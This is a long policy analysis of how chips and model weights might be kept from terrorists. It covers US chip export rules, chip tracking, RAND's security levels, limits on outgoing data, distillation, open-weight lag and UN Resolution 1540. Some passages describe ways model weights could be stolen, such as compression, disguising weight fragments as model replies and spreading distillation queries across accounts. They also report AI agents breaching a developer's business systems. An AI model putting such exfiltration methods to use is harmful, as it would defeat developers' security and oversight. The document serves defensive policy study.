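Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that they know will supply a large amount of computing to a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose parent is headquartered in one of these countries. Exporters and data centres must investigate who their customers are, including any indirect Chinese ownership. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

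The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The licence requirement partly addresses the method used by the smugglers in the Los Angeles case, where the paperwork listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination. Prosecutors said neither destination needed a licence at the time.

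The rule applies only above a threshold, so it does not cover small customers. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", counted across any data centres that work as one. This measure multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, and a customer who rents eight reaches about 1 per cent of it. The test also depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so a terrorist group's front company in an unrestricted country would not trigger it at any size.

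Rented AI chips can also be easier to control than stolen plutonium, because a cloud company can cut off a customer in seconds. To use that power against terrorists, the company would have to know who its small customers are, as banks do. Governments would then need to require identity checks on every business that rents even one server, a much wider duty than the present rule imposes.

### Objections to tracking chips

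In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) relays both statements. Nvidia's later decision to impose checks on neoclouds suggests that at least a basic version of tracking is feasible for customers who cooperate, but it doesn't show that the checks would work against a customer who tries to cheat.

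An owner might cheat by extracting a chip's secret key and installing it in an ordinary computer near the landmark, then moving the chip anywhere. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that makers add seals, and sensors that disable a chip when they detect tampering or extended movement. They expect these measures to be imperfect but to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. The Chip Security Act would require a report to the bureau whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is in a permitted place.

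There could be many of those reports, because chips break and owners switch them off or store them. If a system covered two million chips and 1 per cent did not respond, inspectors would have 20,000 to look for, most of which would not have been smuggled. CSET therefore describes the system's benefit as producing leads for inspectors and raising smugglers' costs. It considers the cost feasible "but non-trivial", and cheaper than relying on physical inspections as the number of chips grows. It also warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

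Timing raises fewer privacy problems than some other methods, because the landmark records a chip's distance and identity but not what it is calculating. The records are more sensitive, since a list of every chip's location and owner would interest competitors, thieves and foreign armed forces. CSET recommends that an independent body certified by the government run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest chips that stop working unless they regularly receive fresh authorisation, much as an owner can lock a stolen iPhone. This remote disabling is the feature most likely to stop a terrorist with a single server, because it works even if nobody finds the machine. But it is also more worrying than location tracking, because foreign buyers would have to trust the issuing authority not to cut them off in a dispute, and a hacker who took control of that authority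 could disable chips in hospitals and banks.

None of this does much about chips that companies have already sold. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that makers could add some of these functions to existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software closest to the hardware. A law-abiding cloud company might install such an update, but a smuggler has good reason to refuse it and can keep the server off the internet. Without the update, governments have to wait for old chips to wear out or become obsolete. That wait is tolerable if the worry is a rival's next big training run. It is a serious gap if the worry is someone running copied models, because the chips most likely to escape any register are already good enough to run them.

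### Have terrorists smuggled chips?

In EconoTimes' account of the five American prosecutions, none involves a terrorist group as the buyer, and all the equipment was bound for China. A Taiwanese indictment of August 2026 also concerns equipment bound for China. It names nine people and alleges that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips arrived there.

The smugglers were private companies and brokers, mostly working for money. If Resolution 1540 covered chips, they would count as non-state actors, much as A. Q. Khan's suppliers did in the nuclear trade. The cases show that private networks can move controlled chips in bulk past inspectors, but not that terrorists have tried to buy any. The United States wrote its rules with Chinese companies in mind.

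The lack of a terrorist case is weak evidence that chip controls are keeping chips from terrorists. These networks were moving hundreds of millions of dollars of equipment when prosecutors found them. A group that wanted one server could buy it through an ordinary business in a country where no export licence is needed, or rent the same chips by the hour, and customs officers would have nothing to find. The group would have more trouble getting the weights of a dangerous model that the developer had not released.

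## Can model weights be kept secret?

Careful measurement can reveal the theft of 8 kg of plutonium because the store is left 8 kg short. This kind of material accounting cannot detect the theft of model weights, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. The owner has to notice the copying while it happens or find traces of it in the system's records afterwards.

Developers often don't notice when their model weights are stolen. RAND (2024), an American research institute, reports in *Securing AI Model Weights* that most intrusions by the best-resourced hackers go on for years before anyone discovers them. A developer that knows of no theft therefore has less reason to be confident that nothing was stolen than the operator of a plutonium store whose measurements match its records.

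A public leak is also permanent. Police can seize a smuggler's uranium, but arresting someone who posted weights online does not remove the copies that others have downloaded. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two. Meta's language model leaked in March 2023, and the head of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed in January 2024 that one of its models had leaked.

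Defenders' main advantage is that a thief must copy nearly all of a large file to get a working model, whereas a thief of pathogens needs only a trace.

### Slowing the copy down

A one-terabyte file of weights contains 8 × 10¹² bits. A connection that carries 100 megabits per second, about as fast as good home broadband, would take about 22 hours to send it. A data centre's connection may be a thousand times faster and would take 80 seconds. If the developer caps the flow out of its secure servers at 1 megabit per second, stealing the file takes about 93 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice. Anthropic has put preliminary limits of this kind on the systems that hold its weights.

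A cap on outgoing data is appealing because defenders don't have to guess the method of attack. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out. But thieves can compress the weights first, which *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) treats as a reason for tighter limits. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut the 93 days to 23.

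A cap on outgoing data is harder to apply to a model in use, because the model has to send replies to customers. A service with a million customers who each receive 1,000 words a day, at about six bytes a word, sends out 6 gigabytes a day. A thief who secretly used 1 per cent of that flow would need more than 45 years to remove a terabyte of weights. If the service had 100 million such customers, it would send out 600 gigabytes a day, and the same theft would take less than six months.

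This may partly explain why the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about limits on output. Some thought the limits incredibly useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate users. Because text compresses much better than weights do, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests having the strongest model send only very short answers to a weaker model, which would then write the full reply. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends letting a message out only if it matches a customer's request, and also checking the replies themselves, since a thief could disguise pieces of the weights as ordinary answers.

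Capping how much data can leave the network does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, so developers also need guards and searches.

### Hackers, insiders, releases and imitators

Outsiders can get a model's weights, or approximate its abilities, in four ways. Hackers can break in and copy the weights. An employee or trusted partner can leak them for money, under threat or on principle. The developer can publish them. Or a competitor can imitate the model without seeing its weights.

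A regime against theft can deal with hackers and insiders, because both take something the owner is trying to keep. It doesn't apply when the owner lawfully publishes the file, but it partly covers imitation.

In distillation, a competitor sends a model many questions, saves the answers, and trains another model to produce similar ones. The new model has different weights but behaves somewhat like the original. RAND lists distillation as a method of attack, along with "model extraction", in which the attacker tries to work out the original weights from the answers. Most of its experts were very unsure how feasible such attacks were.

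Limits on outgoing data barely affect distillation. A million answers of 1,000 words each come to 6 gigabytes, one day's traffic for the smaller service above. RAND recommends limiting how many questions a customer can ask from each account. But an imitator who spread a million questions over 1,000 accounts and 100 days would ask ten a day from each, which looks like ordinary use. The developer would have to discover that one organisation controlled all the accounts. Cloud companies face the same problem of identifying customers when they rent out chips.

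An imitator can learn only from the model's answers. If the developer's filters block advice on growing pathogens, the copy cannot learn that advice from them, though it may still improve at technical reasoning in general. The imitator also needs a reasonably good model to start from and the chips to train it. Distillation therefore suits a company better than a terrorist group, though terrorists would benefit if the company then published the copy.

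Know-how also leaks from developers, which lets a competitor train a similar model from scratch. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that someone can share a useful training method in a brief conversation or learn it from a glance at a screen. Weights are easier to protect, because a company can keep them on a few secured servers where staff can use but not copy them.

### RAND's five security levels

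In 2024 RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts to describe what it would take to protect weights from increasingly capable attackers. It listed 38 methods of attack, from cracking passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It also mentioned a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND then defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop. Each level includes the measures from those below it.

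| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-step logins, regular software updates, access records |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, disloyal employees | Tight limits on who can reach the weights, software that hinders copying, two independent layers of defence |
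| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption while the weights are in use, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight layers |

A company that wants to keep weights from terrorists therefore needs SL3, a much lower standard than protection against Chinese or American intelligence. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from governments. Its experts broadly agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed deeply about the highest. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a determined major power.

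SL3 is sufficient only if a state that steals the weights keeps them safe, as Hendrycks and colleagues assume. A government might pass them to a favoured company with poor security, or lose them to disloyal employees. The same company has to protect every copy it makes, because the weights could be stolen from one forgotten copy on a less secure server even if the others are well protected.

### What the laboratories have reached

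Outside estimates put the leading companies near the security level needed to protect against terrorists. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after an incident in April 2026, rates them as broadly equivalent to SL3. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, puts most of them between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. Companies do not publish enough for outsiders to check either estimate.

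Anthropic describes more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. One requires two people to authorise access to the weights, much as nuclear sites do not let anyone be alone with plutonium. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the 2026 version of the company's safety policy commits it to keep at least this standard for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons, whatever its competitors do.

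Such promises matter more than they did when RAND wrote. By August 2025, four leading developers had said that their strongest models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* notes that these companies' case for safety now rests partly on keeping the weights from extremists, and doubts that all of them have shown they can do so. Several companies published fuller safety frameworks in 2026 as American and European legal deadlines approached, but Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force is still developing prototypes to turn RAND's top security level into a standard that companies could adopt.

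Two incidents in 2026 tested the defences around model weights without exposing the weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that, in April, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. The group could use the model but, as far as the report indicates, did not obtain the weights. Anthropic could end that access, but it could not have stopped the group from using a stolen copy.

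In October, the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. The agents got in through third-party software, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that they reached pay details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said they never reached source code, customer conversations or model weights. It also said that its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Cathedral overstated the implications for national security.

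If Anthropic's account is right, the separation between office software and weights worked. The intrusion could still have helped a real attacker, since pay records and private messages show which employees have access and which might be open to a bribe.

The same defences may also protect less well over time, because AI is making ordinary attackers stronger. RAND defined its levels by the attacker, so a company could meet SL3 in 2026 and fall below it a year later without changing anything. When a software maker writes a security fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw and strike before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

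### How long secrecy lasts

Once an open-weight model can do the same dangerous things as a closed one, a terrorist gains nothing by stealing the closed one. How long it is useful to keep weights secret therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models lagged the frontier by about three months on average. For January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months, or 8 points on its index of general ability, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer for hacking, at six to seven months according to Epoch in October 2026 and four to seven according to the UK's AI Security Institute, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

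These estimates of the lag may be too low, because developers can train their models on public test questions, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?* compared eight private tests with nine public ones and found that open models lagged by eight to ten months on the private tests and four to six on the public ones. An average can also hide a sudden jump in one ability, such as the one Epoch found in Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting software flaws.

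If a closed model acquired a dangerous ability on 1 January, an open-weight model would, on these estimates, match it between April and November. The open model might need a server at first, but Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip caught up with the best systems within a year.

A short lag makes protecting weights both easier and less valuable. A plutonium store has to keep thieves out for as long as the plutonium exists, while a set of weights may need protection for only a year. Even perfect security would then provide only a year's benefit.

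The lag also depends on whether a few companies keep releasing their model weights. Most of the leading Chinese models that outsiders know about are open-weight, according to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, and a Chinese model scored highest among the open-weight models in Epoch's hacking results. If Chinese developers stopped releasing the weights of their best models, secrecy would probably help for longer.

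### Export controls on models

Governments have begun to treat models as export-controlled goods. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring US permission to send the weights of some advanced models to certain countries, including China (Caixin Global, 2025). The Trump administration dropped it in May.

On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the administration's approach as a de facto licensing system, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

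The department could act within days because Anthropic still held the weights and could switch the service off. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order might have stopped further downloads from the company's website, but everyone who already had a copy would have kept it.

China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. The draft covers 23 AI technologies. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, including by systems that autonomously write and alter malicious software, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would apply when a company deploys a restricted model overseas, but not when foreigners use a Chinese model through a website or app. They also would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers.

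According to the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), China's draft rules would require an export licence for a model's core technology if training took at least 10²⁶ operations, if the model had at least two trillion weights, or if it ranked among the world's ten best. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max exceed two trillion weights, but their open versions would be exempt because they are already public. ERNIE 5.0 is about as large but is closed, so it would get no exemption. The draft would also ban some exports outright, including models trained on what China classes as core national data.

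The exemption leaves it unclear whether developers could freely publish new models. AsiaOne reports that open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which suggests that a developer might still need permission to publish a new model above the thresholds. Reuters reported in July that officials had talked to companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes options that ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The public consultation on the October draft closed on 15 November.

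Beijing's motives are largely commercial and strategic. 荣 connects the draft to Manus, an AI start-up that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta before the Chinese government blocked the deal. Terrorists would still find it harder to get a strong model if China kept its best ones closed. But an export control covers only transfers abroad, so it does not keep a model from a group inside the country or prevent theft.

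### Should developers publish weights?

Publishing weights has large benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Researchers can study how the model works internally, and engineers can adapt it to a local language or an unusual task. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that built Anthropic's business, so customers have an alternative if a closed model's price rises.

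Open weights also protect users from losing access. Customers who relied on Anthropic's two withdrawn models in June 2026 went without them for 19 days, but no government could have remotely deleted an open-weight model from a user's own server. A country that fears being cut off by the United States or China has good reason to want models that nobody can withdraw.

One argument against publishing weights is that a developer cannot withdraw a model that turns out to help with pathogens. This supports the red line that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. Publication helps defenders less in biology than in hacking, where they can use the same model to find and repair software flaws. Even in hacking, Epoch's Firefox test shows that an attacker may act before the repair reaches users.

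How much danger a release adds depends on what people can already download. Publishing the fifth open-weight model with a given ability changes little, so the case for waiting is strongest when a model is clearly ahead of every open-weight rival in a dangerous skill. Its developer could give defenders access first and publish the weights once the defenders had fixed what they could. A delay of several months might be enough for hacking, but releasing a model that can help with biological weapons may never be safe, and the developer might have to leave that ability out or keep the weights closed.

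If one developer or government delays releasing a model, another may release a comparable one first. If companies in five countries can train such a model and four keep theirs closed, the fifth can still publish its own for everyone, including terrorists in the other four countries. A limit on open release would therefore have to apply in every country with a company able to train a model that exceeds it.

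## What Resolution 1540 obliges every state to do

Binding every country to a rule normally requires a treaty, which any government can decline to join. The UN Security Council avoided that problem by adopting Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, because member states cannot opt out of Chapter VII decisions.

### The twelve paragraphs

Not all of the twelve numbered paragraphs in UN *Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) are binding. Ahlström explains that the Council creates a legal duty where it "decides" something, and only makes a recommendation where it "calls upon" or "invites" states to act. The first five paragraphs begin with "decides".

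Paragraph 1 forbids states to provide "any form of support" to non-state actors that attempt to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use these weapons or their means of delivery. Ahlström takes "support" to include money, goods and technology as well as finished weapons.

Paragraph 2 requires every state to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from doing any of those things, "in particular for terrorist purposes". The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and anyone who assists or finances such activities. In most countries, parliament has to legislate to meet this requirement.

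Paragraph 3 demands the most work. States must control the weapons and also "related materials", which broadly means the goods and technology for making them. The paragraph has four parts:

- (a) accounting for these items and securing them in production, use, storage and transport;
- (b) physical protection;
- (c) border controls and police work against smuggling and illegal brokering;
- (d) export controls that also cover goods in transit, re-exports, the financing and shipping of exports, and the final user, with penalties for violations.

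For AI, part (a) would correspond to the register of chips that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, part (b) to guarding the servers that hold model weights, and part (d) to the American licensing rules for chips. Paragraph 3 does not mention non-state actors, so a state has to control its materials no matter who might want them.

Paragraph 4 set up the 1540 Committee, made up of the Council's fifteen members, and called upon states to report to it within six months. The reports were to cover steps that states had taken or "intend to take", so a state that had done nothing yet could still report. The committee was to last two years at most, but later resolutions extended its mandate to 30 November 2032, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

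In paragraph 5, the Council decided that the resolution would not displace any part of the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties or change the powers of the nuclear and chemical inspectorates. Without this paragraph, the resolution might have displaced parts of those treaties, because Article 103 of the Charter gives duties under the Charter priority over conflicting duties under any other agreement.

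The remaining paragraphs are recommendations. Paragraph 7 invites states to offer help, if they can, to those that ask for it. Ahlström thought many developing countries might find the controls in paragraph 3 totally unrealistic without such help.

### "Appropriate" and "effective"

The resolution requires "appropriate" and "effective" laws and controls but defines neither word, and the negotiators published no record that might explain what they meant. Ahlström concludes that each state essentially decides for itself. One government might consider a lock and a logbook appropriate for a laboratory's pathogens, while another requires guards and background checks.

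Some of this vagueness was deliberate. In an open debate at the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), six days before the vote, France's ambassador said the Council was setting goals and leaving each state free to choose its own penalties, regulations and practical measures. This freedom made the duties easier to accept but also made it harder to show that a state had broken them.

The resolution imposes no sanctions either. Britain's ambassador said in the debate that any enforcement would need a new Council decision. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) noted that the resolution does not authorise force, and predicted that its success would depend largely on whether the committee and supportive states could get other states to carry it out.

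If a resolution on AI used Resolution 1540's wording, one government could require only RAND's lowest security level for model weights while another required the level meant to stop terrorist groups. A thief would then look for a copy in the country with the weaker requirement.

### Seven months of negotiation

President George W. Bush called for the resolution in a speech to the General Assembly on 23 September 2003. He wanted every member to make the spread of weapons of mass destruction a crime, adopt strict export controls and secure its sensitive materials. Datan (2005) reports in *Security Council Resolution 1540* that Britain had already suggested a counter-proliferation committee to its European partners that year.

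The Council's five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China) exchanged drafts from October 2003 to March 2004. The United States wanted authority to stop and seize shipments of weapons, and the December drafts called on states to "interdict" them if necessary. China was the last of the five to agree, and only after the others had removed that word. The final text calls on states to take "cooperative action" consistent with existing international law.

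Other governments then pressed for changes, as did campaign groups that had obtained the drafts. The sponsors added references to disarmament, which the early drafts had lacked. Datan suspects the sponsors had held these back so that they would have something to concede. The United States resisted a follow-up committee until two weeks before the vote.

Six countries without a seat on the Council, including Canada, Mexico and South Africa, asked for the open debate, which took place on 22 April 2004. More than a quarter of the UN's members asked to speak, and the Council gave them four minutes each.

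All fifteen members voted for the resolution on 28 April, at the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004). Pakistan's ambassador said that three rounds of revision had made its vote possible. At Pakistan's request, the sponsors had grouped the binding paragraphs together to make clear that the others were not binding. A. Q. Khan's trade in nuclear technology had come to light only the year before, and Pakistan also welcomed the word "henceforth" in the preamble because it meant that the duties did not apply to past events.

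### Fifteen states legislating for 191

Before 2001 the Council had mostly used Chapter VII against particular threats in particular places. After the September attacks it adopted Resolution 1373, which imposed on every state general duties to fight terrorism. Parts of that resolution came from a treaty on terrorist financing that governments had already negotiated. Datan points out that Resolution 1540 was not based on any such treaty.

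Many governments objected to being bound in this way. Iran said in *Statement by Mr. Danesh-Yazdi on the Draft Resolution on Nonproliferation* that the Charter gave the Council no authority to act as a "global legislature". India asked who would monitor the monitors, and said it would not accept outside rules on matters that belonged to its parliament. Pakistan argued that a body in which five nuclear-armed states hold vetoes was the wrong one to oversee non-proliferation. The Philippines, which supported the draft, observed that countries without such weapons would have the same duties as those that make them.

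Ahlström finds the legal objection weak. The Charter does not define a "threat to the peace", so the Council has considerable discretion to decide what counts as one, and the Charter's list of non-military measures is open-ended. But a lawful decision can still be unfair. Ahlström suggests using how fully states carried out the resolution to judge whether they accepted the Council's authority.

Supporters replied that a treaty would be slow and have gaps. Singapore told the UN Security Council that negotiations could take years. Britain added that nobody knew how much a treaty would cover, or whether states would agree on one. New Zealand valued the resolution partly because it would bind states that had deliberately stayed outside the existing treaties.

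Negotiators took seven years to complete the convention on nuclear terrorism, and the General Assembly adopted it in April 2005, a year after Resolution 1540. Waiting for it would have caused little delay, but it covers only nuclear terrorism and binds only the states that join it. Gaps in treaty coverage are therefore a stronger argument for the resolution than speed.

Several governments saw the resolution as temporary. New Zealand called it a "critical stopgap measure", and Algeria wanted talks on a treaty to start alongside it. The resolution is still in force more than twenty years later.

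### Two definitions

A footnote to the UN Security Council's *S/RES/1540* (2004) defines the main terms. A non-state actor is a person or organization acting without the lawful authority of any state, so the term covers an official who sells bomb designs privately but not a private firm that makes warheads for its government.

The definition of a non-state actor is harder to apply when a government ignores what a group is doing. Ahlström considers Khan's network a clear example. Datan is unsure, because the network was closely tied to the Pakistani state, which deliberately blurred who had authorised what. The same doubt would arise over a chip smuggler whose government quietly approved of the smuggling.

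"Related materials" are materials, equipment and technology that could be used to design, develop, produce or use the weapons or their means of delivery. They must also be covered by "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or appear on a national control list.

The "arrangements" are informal groups of supplier countries that agree on which goods to control. They include the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological goods. Pakistan objected that a closed group's list could not bind countries outside it. South Africa wanted the resolution to have its own list, because otherwise states would each control different goods, and the duties might apply to hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics.

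Ahlström notes that the resolution does not specify whose national list counts. If any state's list were enough, the United States could put an AI chip on its list and oblige every other country to control it. That is hard to reconcile with what the United States said in the debate, when it assured states that the resolution would not force them to adopt the rules of groups they had not joined. The safer reading is that each state must control what is on its own list and what its treaties and arrangements cover.

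### Four hard cases

A developer with a government licence to build and store a powerful model acts under lawful authority, so it is not a non-state actor as long as it keeps to the licence. The same is true of a laboratory with a permit to handle anthrax. Paragraph 3 still requires the government to make the laboratory secure its anthrax, and would require it to make the developer secure its model if the model counted as a related material.

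An unlicensed developer is harder to classify. Where no law requires a licence to train a model, the state has neither authorised nor forbidden the company's work. In the debate, the American ambassador described non-state actors as "those not authorized by the State", which would include nearly every AI company. Hardly any would count if lawful authority only meant obeying the law. The choice of definition makes little difference under Resolution 1540, because paragraph 2 prohibits only the weapons and their means of delivery, and a general-purpose model is neither. But if a resolution banned non-state actors from holding dangerous models, governments might have to license developers or shut them down under the ambassador's definition.

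Software that helps design a pathogen passes the second test for related materials because it could be used to design a biological weapon. Whether it passes the first test depends on the lists. Kim (2024) writes in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI is not generally a controlled item on its own, but becomes subject to controls when someone combines it with a controlled item. Kim gives the example of an engineer who uses common anomaly-detection techniques to write software that detects faults in equipment for producing controlled materials.

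Putting AI itself on a list is difficult. When the United States tried in 2020 to define a type of image-analysis software it wanted to control, one criterion was that the software used a particular kind of neural network to find objects. Companies, including ride-hailing firms, objected that this only described a widely used technique. A list could instead name an ability, such as the expert virology in Hendrycks and colleagues' red line, but officials would then have to test a model to find out whether it was on the list.

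Paragraph 2 applies even if the software is not on any list. The laws it requires make it a crime to use the software to try to make a biological weapon, or to knowingly supply the software for that purpose. The resolution therefore already covers the misuse of AI to make these weapons, but it may not impose a duty to guard the AI beforehand.

When a model is rented through the cloud, users receive only its answers, so customs officers have nothing to inspect. Paragraph 3(d) covers services, but only those connected with an export, such as finance and transport. A government could treat an answer containing controlled technical information as an export. To comply, the developer would have to check what the answers contained or know who was asking.

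### From the item to the user

According to Kim, officials deciding on an export licence usually weigh what the item can do, where it is going, what the buyer says it is for, and who the buyer is. Kim argues that AI makes the first three less informative.

The item reveals little because the same techniques appear in products of every kind. The destination also reveals little, because a seller can email software and a buyer can rent advanced chips in another country without importing any. The stated purpose is unreliable because the buyer can retrain the model. Kim cites a surveillance system that researchers trained on ordinary daytime colour pictures and then adapted for night use with a set of infrared images, without needing the original data. A buyer could retrain civilian drone software for military targets in the same way.

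That leaves the user, and South Africa's ambassador made a similar point about ordinary goods in 2004. A terrorist group will probably apply for an export licence through a front company, so shared intelligence about the real buyer matters more than whether the item is on a list.

Kim worries about what happens when governments start judging buyers. They can agree about prominent terrorist organisations but see other threats differently. If the foreign ministry has more say than non-proliferation officials, a refusal may reflect rivalry between states, and the buyer's government may well take it that way. Controls that the Council aimed at terrorists would then gradually become controls on other countries, as some governments feared in 2004.

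The November 2026 American rule on remote access to chips fits this prediction because it depends on where a large customer is headquartered.

Kim's argument applies better to software and cloud services than to hardware or unreleased weights. The item still matters for hardware and weights, because inspectors can count chips and a developer can identify the file it has to protect. Checking users also does not have to mean checking nationalities. Cloud companies in every country could screen customers against a UN sanctions list of people and groups linked to al-Qaeda, which the preamble to Resolution 1540 mentions. But that list contains only names that governments already know, so it would miss a front company.

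### Reading AI into the resolution, or adopting another

Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, argues that Resolution 1540 already covers one kind of AI. The resolution's definition of "means of delivery" includes unmanned systems "specially designed" to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so an autonomous system built for that purpose would count. Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, responds to such readings by arguing that AI improves delivery systems but is not one itself. The two positions are compatible, because a drone built to spray nerve agent is a means of delivery whether a person or a program flies it, but the program alone probably is not.

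Both think that most other AI falls outside the resolution. Punzi argues that it covers only things made specifically for spreading these weapons. That is true of means of delivery, but a related material only has to be something that "could be used" for a weapon. Nicolini argues that states have always understood related materials to mean things like toxins, chemical ingredients and specialised equipment, never AI. This argument is better because practice helps settle what vague words mean. But the definition also includes "technology", and Datan reports that the drafters added "equipment and technology" to paragraph 3 in December 2003. A government would have good grounds for listing an AI model as a related material if the model could help design a biological weapon.

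Reading AI into the resolution this way needs no Security Council vote. Paragraph 6 already encourages states to draw up control lists, and any state could add AI models that help with these weapons to its list. But only states that chose to list such models would have a duty to guard them, so a group could look for the same model in a country that had not listed it.

This approach also cannot cover dangers unconnected with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It would exclude a model that could shut down a power grid, as well as Nicolini's main example, the Kargu-2. This Turkish attack drone may have chosen its own targets in Libya in 2020, although experts dispute that. Stretching the resolution's wording to cover such cases would probably revive the objections of 2004, when governments accepted the text on assurances that its purpose was narrow.

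Punzi wants the Council to widen Resolution 1540 to explicitly cover AI's effect on the development and spread of these weapons. Nicolini suggests either amending it to include AI or adopting a separate resolution on emerging technologies. An amendment would keep the committee and duties that states already know, but technologically advanced states would probably resist it. A separate resolution could suit the technology better but might take years to negotiate.

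Both routes need nine votes in the Council and no veto from a permanent member, because amending Resolution 1540 also means adopting a new resolution. The United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are based, could therefore each block either one. If both agreed, the Council might act as quickly as it did in 2004. Other countries could then complain, as Pakistan did about nuclear weapons, that the states with the most dangerous technology were writing the rules for everyone else.

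A resolution on AI would need more than minor changes to the text of 1540. Under paragraph 2, states can ban private possession of nuclear and biological weapons outright because private people have no lawful need for them. But private companies make most of the leading AI models, and millions of people use them lawfully. Paragraph 3 is easier to adapt. The Council could require each state to make developers account for and secure the unreleased weights of models above a stated level of ability, and could set a minimum security standard instead of asking for "appropriate" measures. It could still draw on paragraph 2 to require states to criminalize holding stolen weights. Neither duty would affect models whose weights the developer has already published.

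## How far states have complied with Resolution 1540, and what that implies for an AI mandate

No inspectorate checks whether states comply with Resolution 1540. Outsiders learn about compliance mostly from governments' own reports, which the 1540 Committee collects and sorts.

### How the Committee records compliance

Each state is supposed to send the Committee a national report on its laws and controls. By March 2026, 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent at least one, according to *Non-Proliferation*, a briefing by the research group Security Council Report. Some of these reports are long out of date. Liberia, for example, last submitted one in 2013, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

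The 1540 Committee records each state's measures in a matrix, a table with a field for every element of what the resolution requires. One field might list a law against private possession of nerve agents, and another the rules for securing pathogens. The Committee's *1540 Matrices* carries a disclaimer that the tables do not prejudge any discussion elsewhere of whether a state is meeting its obligations. A full matrix therefore does not prove compliance. An empty field may reflect a law that the state never reported rather than a breach.

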